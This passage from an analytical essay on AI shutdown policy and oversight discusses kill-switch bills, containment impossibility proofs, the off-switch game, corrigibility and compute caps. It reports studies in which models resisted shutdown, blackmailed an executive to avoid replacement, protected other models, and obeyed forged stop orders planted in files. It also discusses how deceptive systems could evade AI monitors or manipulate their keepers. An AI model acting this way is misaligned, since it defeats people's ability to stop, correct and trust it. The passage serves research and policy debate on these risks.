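With these invented figures, slowing the model down is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 0.3 per cent. A full shutdown is better only above 6 per cent, because 10*p* − 0.2 exceeds 7*p* − 0.02 when *p* is greater than 0.06. An official with only a vague warning could therefore slow the model down immediately and use the time gained to investigate. The calculation would change for a system that reacts to a partial measure by hiding or copying itself, because slowing it down first could waste the only chance to stop it.

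Officials should know whom to call before an emergency happens. Colgan and colleagues complain that policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. A government could find gaps in its procedures with a drill in which officials receive a report about an unnamed agent, trace the agent to a data centre, obtain a practice court order and switch off a test machine. They should time each step separately, because the June order tested only the easiest one, a developer turning off its own model. The drill should sometimes include an operator who doesn't answer the phone and a log that turns out to be false.

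### Objections to the shutdown power

A government could abuse a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports that some people suspected the June order was another attempt to target the company. Nobody has proved this, but the secrecy around the order made it hard to rule out.

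The power to order a shutdown can influence a company even when no one uses it. Bove noted in July that Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public faced the risk of the government turning off its models "whenever it sees fit." An official could exploit a company's fear of a shutdown to demand changes that no statute allows.

Supporters can make a good argument that the power already exists in practice and that the AI Kill Switch Act would impose more conditions on it. The Secretary would have to identify a covered incident, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and the company could go to court. But these protections are weaker than they look. The Secretary would hear the first appeal against the Secretary's own order, and could reject it by doing nothing. The bill would also exempt companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might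 never see the evidence. It would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient could use those powers instead.

A better design might let the Secretary order an immediate stop that expires after, say, 72 hours unless an independent judge extends it. A company facing an abusive order would then lose three days of business rather than wait weeks for a hearing, and the government could still act quickly in an emergency.

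Shutting down a model also harms the people who depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a compulsory switch would cause a catastrophe. This could happen if, for example, criminals or a hostile state took control of the switch and disabled a model that hospitals and power companies rely on. The switch becomes a more attractive target as more services depend on the model.

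The bill would partly address the harm to users. When writing its rules, Homeland Security would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to slow a model down or move essential services to a backup or earlier version. In June Anthropic's other models stayed available, which gave many customers a fallback. Customers would not have that option if all of a company's models shared the same fault.

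Protecting the switch from attackers requires ordinary security measures, such as having two people in different places approve a full shutdown. Each extra approval slows the response, so it makes sense to require only one person's approval to suspend an account. The risk of attack is hardly a reason to have no switch, since a company that runs a model for its customers must be able to turn it off anyway.

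Perhaps the most difficult objection concerns when officials may act. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that current proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. It also cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. With the public worried, a vague law might tempt officials to order a shutdown just to be seen doing something.

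H.R. 9917 does name the decision-maker and list the possible measures, so the criticism applies mainly to its triggers. Suppose a company's office agent is meant only to mark duplicate files but deletes them instead. Under a literal reading of the bill, the agent has pursued a goal its operator did not intend. If it runs on a covered model, Homeland Security could declare a loss of control because of a few deleted files. The proportionality requirement should prevent a drastic response, but the Secretary decides what is proportionate.

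The trigger of ten deaths or $100 million in damage is much clearer, but by the time an incident meets it, it is too late to protect the first victims. An agent gives no earlier signal that is as easy to measure as a fall in share prices, so legislators could instead require stronger evidence for stronger interventions. A suspicious sign, such as an agent concealing its actions from a monitor, might justify slowing the model down or suspending an account for a day. A full shutdown might require confirmed harm, or signs from two independent sources that the system is resisting control.

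## Whether people can oversee a system more capable than they are

A rule requiring stronger evidence for stronger interventions works only if officials can judge the evidence. A superintelligent system might produce plans that no official can understand, and might identify exactly which warning signs its overseers look for. Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that oversight of such a system must fail, while others try to design systems that would have a reason to accept oversight. Tests on current models provide some evidence, although none is superintelligent.

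### What the halting problem rules out

The best-known impossibility argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They ask whether anyone could write a program that inspects any other program, along with the data it will run on, and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people. Their proof that nobody can has four steps:

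1. Assume that such a harm checker exists.
2. Pick any program and ask whether it will ever finish. Some programs never do, for example because they search for a number that does not exist.
3. Write a second program that first runs the chosen program in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
4. Give this second program to the harm checker. The harm occurs only if the chosen program finishes, so the checker's answer also reveals whether it finishes.

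The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the harm checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent system could run any program on data as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody could guarantee to contain it.

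The proof is sound, but it does not depend on the system being intelligent. An ordinary laptop can also run arbitrary programs, so a perfect harm checker for laptops is just as impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues accepted in an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are still confident that their phones will not start a nuclear war. They doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligent system, but that doubt does not follow from the theorem.

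The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers want to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs and is easier to check. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this and thought such restrictions would make the system useless against problems like epidemics and poverty. That conclusion seems too quick, because a system might reason without restriction about a vaccine but be allowed to deliver only a recipe, which chemists could then test.

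*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a design of this kind. It gives a model a fixed number of steps, so that it always finishes, and passes the output to a judge program. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default answer. The guarantee holds however the model works inside, but it covers only one output at a time. When the model runs in a loop as an agent, the judge could approve every step of a sequence that does harm as a whole, as in the earlier example of the leaked medical history. Melo and colleagues would therefore also cap the total number of steps, after which the agent must reach a final state it cannot leave.

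The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "unknown" and treats that answer as a refusal. Suppose officials submit 1,000 programs, ten of them harmful. The checker proves 700 harmless and refuses the other 300, including all ten harmful ones. It has approved nothing dangerous, but it has refused 290 harmless programs. The theorem implies only that no checker can avoid both kinds of mistake for every possible program. A time limit deals with another worry, which Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, raises in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. If the checker gave no answer, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already contained it. With a one-hour limit, a program is refused if the checker hasn't answered within the hour.

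Defining harm is a harder problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a perfect definition exists, and Melo and colleagues call the judge program the main practical difficulty. An engineer can state precisely that an agent must not make payments, and perhaps prove that it can't, but nobody can state as precisely that a system's economic advice must not damage the country over the next ten years.

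In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. He is partly right, because small risks add up. If each plan a system carried out had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and it carried out 1,000 plans a day, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be 1 − 0.999999³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 31 per cent. But this supports having fewer dangerous plans and much lower error rates, rather than requiring complete safety. Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, but people safely use many things without such a proof.

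### Matching a system's options or removing them

The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described another limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby's law of requisite variety compares the number of different situations a system can create with the number of different responses its regulator has. If any given response leads to a different outcome in each situation, then

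**number of outcomes ≥ number of situations ÷ number of responses.**

If the ministry's agent can cause 12 kinds of trouble and the duty officer has three responses, the officer must use the same response for at least four kinds, and will therefore get at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. The officer needs at least 12 responses to always get an acceptable outcome if only one is acceptable. A superintelligent system could presumably create thousands of situations its overseers had never considered, which makes overseeing it look hopeless.

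But the officer doesn't need nine more responses if the ministry can remove nine of the situations. The limits on the agent's account described earlier might leave only three kinds of trouble, and three responses are enough for those. A small organisation can regulate a complicated one in this way, just as a bank doesn't need to predict every scheme a clerk might devise if the clerk has no key to the vault.

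A stop, such as a trading halt on a stock exchange, also breaks the law's assumption, because it leads to the same outcome in every situation. A stop helps only where that outcome is acceptable, which it often isn't for a system that pays benefits or runs a power grid.

People can remove only the options they know a system has. OpenAI's agents turned an internal service into a message board, and presumably nobody had listed that service as a way for the agents to communicate. A more capable system would probably find more such routes. Listing the few things a system may do and blocking everything else is therefore safer than listing the things it may not do.

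### Why a system might accept its off switch

The harm checker and Ashby's law are both about containing the system from outside. Another approach is to give the system a reason to let people intervene. By default it may have a reason not to. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even a system without a survival instinct may have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish its task.

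Russell and three colleagues turned this into a simple model. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Take an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

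- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot trying to serve a person's interests never gains by disabling its off switch if the person always chooses correctly. Such a person blocks the robot's action exactly when it would do harm. If the robot also considers both good and bad results possible, it strictly prefers to leave the decision to the person.

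Real overseers make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20), or 8 − 12*e*. This falls below 4 once *e* exceeds one third, and the robot then does better by ignoring the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They assume a particular pattern of human error, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error.

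As the robot becomes more certain, it takes less human error to make deferring worse than acting. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it ignores any overseer who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. A more capable system will tend to have less reason to defer, both because it will often have good grounds to be more certain and because people will probably make more mistakes when judging plans they barely understand.

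Within the model, the robot's defiance benefits the person if the robot's estimate is right. Suppose it estimates a 0.8 probability of a good result when the true probability is 0.3, and the overseer errs 40 per cent of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 4 and deferring 3.2, so it acts. The true values are −11 and −3.8. Even this poor overseer would have prevented most of the loss, but the robot overruled the overseer because of the same overestimate that made oversight necessary.

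Designers could make the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is too uncertain is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. The original game also does not cover a robot that can learn about people's wishes in other ways. Such a robot might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

Later versions of the game give the two players different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a fully informed AI need never defer to the person, which is discouraging about superintelligence. It also finds cases in which telling the person more makes the AI defer less, so a rule that forces a system to share information could in principle backfire. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, with an AI that learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone.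 How readily it asks depends on whether training rewarded the right behaviour.

### Designing a system that accepts correction

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists their four conditions: the system tolerates or helps attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and makes sure people can still correct it as it develops.

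Soares and colleagues tried to make a system accept shutdown by changing its goals. If the system expects to gain 50 points by continuing, the designer could award it 50 points for being shut down. At 40 points it would resist shutdown, and at 60 it would try to cause it. At exactly 50 it would be indifferent, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this method could achieve indifference at best.

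*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system might manipulate people into turning it off, for instance by threatening to do damage. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks. A system that causes trouble in order to be shut down would be easier to deal with than one that causes trouble to avoid it, though it could still endanger the people it threatens.

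In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result about an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain standard ways and that is indifferent to tampering with its shutdown button for its own sake. If the agent expects better results with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent people from pressing it. If it expects worse results, it will press the button itself. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the button being pressed and unpressed.

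Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns from a request to shut down. A dog that would prefer to eat something disgusting may still drop it when asked. A request from a worried person is also evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong, and an agent that cares about human wishes would take it into account. Thorstad accepts that agents will not always do what people want, but sees a large difference between that and an agent that continues towards a catastrophe after people have urgently told it to stop.

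This shows that the theorem alone does not make catastrophe likely. But the reply assumes that the agent cares about human wishes, and overseers may be unable to verify this in a system that understands them better than they understand it. A system that cared only about its training score would also receive the request, and might take it as a warning and act faster.

Thornley's own proposal is an agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents like this to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to pick a length for the game at random and then collect as many coins as they could in that time. Thorstad calls the resulting loss of performance a high "safety tax". In a hypothetical case where a short game offered one coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent would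 learn to collect 100 and the neutral agent would average about 50. A government might gladly accept that loss in an agent that could do serious damage, but a company in a competitive market would have a strong reason to avoid it.

### When every check depends on the same judgement

Institutions usually rely on several checks in case one fails. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that a large enough gap in ability would make many of these checks fail at once. Rost's test case is a superintelligent system to which a constitution gives limited powers, such as verifying that countries comply with a treaty. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job and that people have the legal right to suspend it.

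Rost compares this with a central bank. The bank may explain its reasoning badly, but its officials still have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its leaders. Legislators can use these powers because they employ economists and can see whether inflation is on target. If they could not follow a more capable system's reasoning, evaluate its answers or tell whether it had done well, then transparency, questioning, sanctions and citizens' ability to contest its decisions would all fail for the same reason.

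If three checks each miss a serious abuse 20 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three miss it in 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of cases. If they instead fail together, whenever the overseers misjudge the system, all three miss it in 20 per cent of cases, and a fourth check that fails for the same reason would not help.

One could object that a ruler defined as incomprehensible was bound to fail Rost's standards, because they come from political theories that assume citizens can understand their rulers. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards can distinguish between ordinary institutions, but it doesn't really answer the objection about an incomprehensible ruler.

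A more practical difficulty for the argument is that some checks require very little judgement. Ancient Rome sometimes appointed a dictator in an emergency, for no more than six months. People could tell when the term was over even if they didn't understand the dictator's strategy. A spending cap or an expiry date on an agent's credentials works in the same way. Rost also uses the Roman example, but stresses that social pressure and the threat of consequences made dictators step down. A legal deadline doesn't constrain a system that can ignore it, so these checks depend on people keeping practical control of the money, computers and credentials.

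### Whether current models stop when told to

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI models accept shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs in the original version of the test. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials and a highest rate of 97 per cent across all versions.

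Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent. When researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared.

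Thorstad gives four reasons to be cautious about these results. The test involved no serious harm, it covered a single task, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and better instructions could remove that resistance. On this reading, the models resisted because their user had given them a task to finish and it was unclear which instruction took priority.

That explanation may well be right, but it is only partly reassuring. Someone who needs to stop an agent cares more about whether it stops than about why it didn't. The theoretical worry was always that a system would resist shutdown to finish its task, even without a separate wish to survive. The cause still matters for predicting future behavior. Better wording should fix the problem if the agent is confused, but if it is persisting in pursuit of a goal, training agents to complete longer and harder tasks could make the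 problem worse.

Other experiments put models under more pressure. *The Law of Stop* describes an Anthropic study in which leading models learned that a fictional company planned to replace them, and blackmailed the responsible executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. The scenario was designed to provoke misconduct, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail someone. Fortune (2026) covered a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

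Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether models obey an order to stop in more ordinary situations. They took records of programming and computer tasks, inserted a stop order at various points, and asked seven recent models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop on average 0.8 per cent of the time in one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent in another and 1.4 per cent in recordings of real developers at work.

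The table shows the results for the set with the most failures. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a false stop order in a file or database result that the agent had to read.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
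| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown orders it could not verify and none of those it could, which looks more like caution about impostors than an attempt to keep running. This caution is useful because an agent that obeys any shutdown order it finds in a file, as Gemini usually did, would let any outsider who could plant a file switch off a hospital's systems. Giving agents a way to verify orders largely removes the need to choose between an agent that ignores some real orders and one that obeys fake ones.

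Caution can't explain all the failures, because in the recordings of real developers about 61 per cent of them came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some models gave priority to the task or to handing in work that was nearly finished. When told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures look like confusion, since some models agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone.

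These results do not show that more capable models resist more. Qwen 3.8 27B is a fairly small model and had the highest rate in the table, while Fable 5 had the lowest when it could check the order. In Schlatter's test, however, the three most capable models resisted most. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, which is a problem for all the results. Biyani and colleagues tried to reduce this problem, and outside judges found their tests harder to recognise as tests when the tests used real developers' conversations.

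Even a low rate of non-compliance matters if a government has to stop many agents at once. At 3.6 per cent, an order to stop 1,000 agents would leave about 36 still working. The order should therefore go to the agents first, so that they can save their work, and the operator should then revoke their credentials whether or not they comply.

### How well weaker AI judges stronger AI

Optimists reply that people could use other AI systems to help them oversee a superintelligent one, an approach called scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides which is right. In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its own work. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems that have learned what people prefer help to evaluate and train stronger ones.

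These methods depend on checking being easier than doing. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can check a proposed pair in an instant by having a computer multiply them. A weak overseer can rely on a strong system for tasks like that. It is much less clear how to check a proposed pension reform, whose effects may take twenty years to appear.

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. The study uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and express how likely one player is to beat another. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9 per cent of the points. Engels used four games in which a weaker AI overseer faces a stronger AI, fitted curves to the results, and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

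| Game | Success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. They are also for oversight that already uses a ladder of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The ladder narrows the capability gap at each step but adds places to fail. If each of five steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the whole ladder would succeed 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the time. A bad model at an early step could also approve every model above it.

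Anthropic's live monitors did much better on the break-ins described earlier, but Claude had apparently not tried to conceal those. In a game, the stronger AI is trying to beat its overseer. AI overseers may therefore be good at catching careless or mistaken systems but much worse at catching deceptive ones. If so, a good record with current agents would be a poor guide to how they would do with later ones.

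The overseer may need to catch the system only once, an advantage that a single round of a game leaves out. An overseer that finds one hidden flaw in ten has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one out of twenty, if its chances of finding each flaw are independent. But it gets only one chance if the system needs to misbehave only once. And if the system has discovered a type of flaw that the overseer never notices, it can hide all twenty. Using overseers from different developers would help if they have different blind spots, but models trained on similar data may share them.

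*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how oversight might get worse as systems improve. It treats auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards as separate tasks. An AI assistant might help a lot with one of these, as one did in Anthropic's search of old transcripts, but little with another.

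### Controlling the system's surroundings

The optimists' other reply is that overseers don't have to be cleverer than a system if they control everything around it. They decide which computers it runs on, what it can see and which of its outputs reach the world. They can also run the same model a thousand times with small changes and compare what it does, and the model may not know which run is real. The controls can be much simpler than the system, just as a bank vault's time lock is much simpler than a burglar but can't be persuaded to open early.

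In the off-switch game, the robot's confidence matters only because the robot can bypass the person. If it has no access to the switch, an overseer who errs 40 per cent of the time can still stop it, whatever the robot thinks of that overseer's judgement. Rost sees few ways in which a superintelligent system would accept correction. One is to build it so that it cannot resist, which Rost says nobody has yet demonstrated for a system of that ability.

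People are probably the weakest part of such an arrangement, because they can be persuaded. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that even a system that only answers questions could manipulate its keepers into letting it out. They also mention a proposal to allow only yes-or-no answers. This drastically reduces the system's options, in the spirit of Ashby's law, but the number of possible messages doubles with every answer, so thirty answers can pick out any one of about a billion (2³⁰). The keepers would also have to limit the number of questions and have someone who has never communicated with the system approve anything important it recommends.

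Tight limits also make a system less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people isolate a superintelligent system so completely that it is safe but useless. Most real decisions would lie in between. A ministry might start with an agent that can only draft letters, then let it send them because checking each one takes too long, and then let it handle payments because a neighbouring ministry's agent already does. Each step might be reasonable, but together they would give up control of the agent's surroundings without anyone having decided to do so.

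## Limiting what is built and how far society depends on it

If nobody could stop a superintelligent system once it was running, the state would have to prevent people from building it. Legislators in the United States and Britain proposed bans in September 2026. Other proposals would limit the use of AI to improve AI, or the computing power a developer may use. The state may also need to limit its own dependence on much weaker systems, because being able to switch a system off is little use if the government can't manage without it.

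### Two proposed bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

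The comparison with humans depends on which humans and which tasks officials choose. A model that beats the average adult on 70 of 100 tasks, but the best specialists on only 30, would be superintelligent by the first comparison and not by the second. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, uses an even broader definition. It covers systems that only "match" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

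A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would work for companies that obey the law, but a company that intended to break it would be unlikely to submit a plan, so the department would need another way to detect violations.

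The campaign group ControlAI wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Britain on 8 September. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This definition avoids any comparison with human intelligence. But officials can't safely test whether a system could defeat the army, and the wording might cover a narrow hacking program that helped criminals evade the police, even though nobody would call it superintelligent.

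ControlAI's draft therefore also regulates four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data. Inspectors could enter a developer's premises, test its systems and forbid it to watch or record the tests. This restriction is sensible, because a developer that knew the tests could train its model to pass them. The draft also protects whistleblowers and applies the same prohibitions to the government as to companies. The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment.

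Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that British bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and that the American bill conflicts with Trump administration policy. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the British government won't support Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures on national security.

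### Definitions that catch today's AI

The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to hack into computers and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

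This seems to me to be a drafting problem with serious consequences, rather than a reason to reject every ban.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. The sponsors may well want to stop the strongest current models, but the bill already has a temporary pause for those. A model with a precursor trait would fall under the permanent ban, and a trait like deceiving humans, which Roll Call also lists, might cover a program that bluffs at poker. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the department to publish a test and a pass mark for each trait before anyone can go to prison over it.

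ControlAI's draft has a similar weakness. It treats work designed to improve a precursor skill as work towards superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A company might therefore commit an offence by training a model to break into its clients' networks, even if the company's aim is to report the weak points.

### Capping recursive self-improvement

Besides its shutdown proposals, California's November report proposes a cap on recursive self-improvement. Casar wants a short federal bill on this and thinks some Republicans might support it. The case for a cap is that a developer could use recursive self-improvement to go from a manageable system to an unmanageable one without outsiders noticing, since the work needs no customers or public release.

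It is hard to say how much self-improvement is too much. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in research. Suppose a law barred developers from using AI to more than double the speed of their research, and a project took eight months with AI. The developer complied if the project would have taken ten months without AI (a speed-up of 1.25 times), but broke the law if it would have taken eighteen (2.25 times). Nobody can observe how long the project would have taken without AI, so an inspector would have to guess, and would need the company's internal records to do so.

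ControlAI's draft would ban AI systems from doing AI research if they choose or materially influence its goals or methods, unless a person has specified or approved these before each material stage. An inspector could check this from approval logs. But if an AI system proposes 200 experiments a day and a researcher spends two minutes on each, approving them takes nearly seven hours. Approval would probably become automatic, as with the steps of the ministry's agent, and the company would still have a complete set of signatures.

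### Counting chips

Computing power is easier to measure, because officials can count AI chips and audit their use without having to decide how intelligent a system is. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) points out that software crosses borders and costs almost nothing to copy, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. He compares the chips to enriched uranium.

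The Sanders–Casar bill uses such a measure for its temporary pause, which covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

To see what 10²⁵ operations involves, take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and assume that it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice:

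- Operations per chip per second: 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴.
- Operations per chip per day: 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 = 3.456 × 10¹⁹.
- Chip-days needed: 10²⁵ ÷ (3.456 × 10¹⁹) = about 289,000.

The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach the cap, and to reach one a hundred times higher. The calculations use 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
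|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 289 days |

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, reaching 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. That is about a seventh of the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, so the pause would affect many more developers than the shutdown power would. A low threshold is also harder to enforce, because 1,000 chips could fit in an ordinary building and reach 10²⁵ operations within a year. Reaching 10²⁷ in a reasonable time would require an enormous site.

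ControlAI's draft would rely on providers of computing power to help detect breaches. It leaves the threshold to later regulations, but it requires designated providers to record who uses their computing power, how much they use and, if known, why. Providers would also file regular returns on their largest customers. If a developer rented 10,000 chips from three providers, each would see only its own share, and the Home Secretary would have to add up the returns. With returns every 90 days, a 29-day training run could end two months before anyone in government saw it. The draft's separate duty to report suspicions might alert the government sooner, but only if a provider suspected something.

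Aguirre proposes building the limits into the chips, much as phones already block unapproved operating systems. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set number of operations until it receives a new permit. If each permit covered 10²³ operations, a cluster of 10,000 chips would use one up in about seven hours, so a regulator could end a forbidden run the same day by withholding the next permit. The main gap is that chips without these features would remain in use for years, and a country outside the agreement could make its own.

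Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), work that now takes 289,000 chip-days would take about 9,000 after five years, or nine days on 1,000 chips. After ten years it would take ten chips about four weeks. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but it would eventually have to inspect universities and hospitals. A cap would probably also slow the invention of better algorithms, since that takes experiments on many chips. Even so, it would only gain a government some years, which it would have to use to find something better.

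### Rivals who do not stop

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was leading China by a lot. If he is right, an American ban would let China win. Sobel had already argued in PoliticsHome, before introducing the British bill, that nobody would control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods, so it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, likewise argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing such technology.

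How well this argument works depends on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. Suppose there are two countries, and whichever builds a superintelligent system loses control of it with probability *p*. Using invented numbers, winning has a payoff of 100, falling behind has a payoff of −50, and loss of control has a payoff of −1,000 for each country. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning.

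- Both stop: 0 for each.
- Both race: 25(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* for each.
- One races while the other stops: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* for the one that races.

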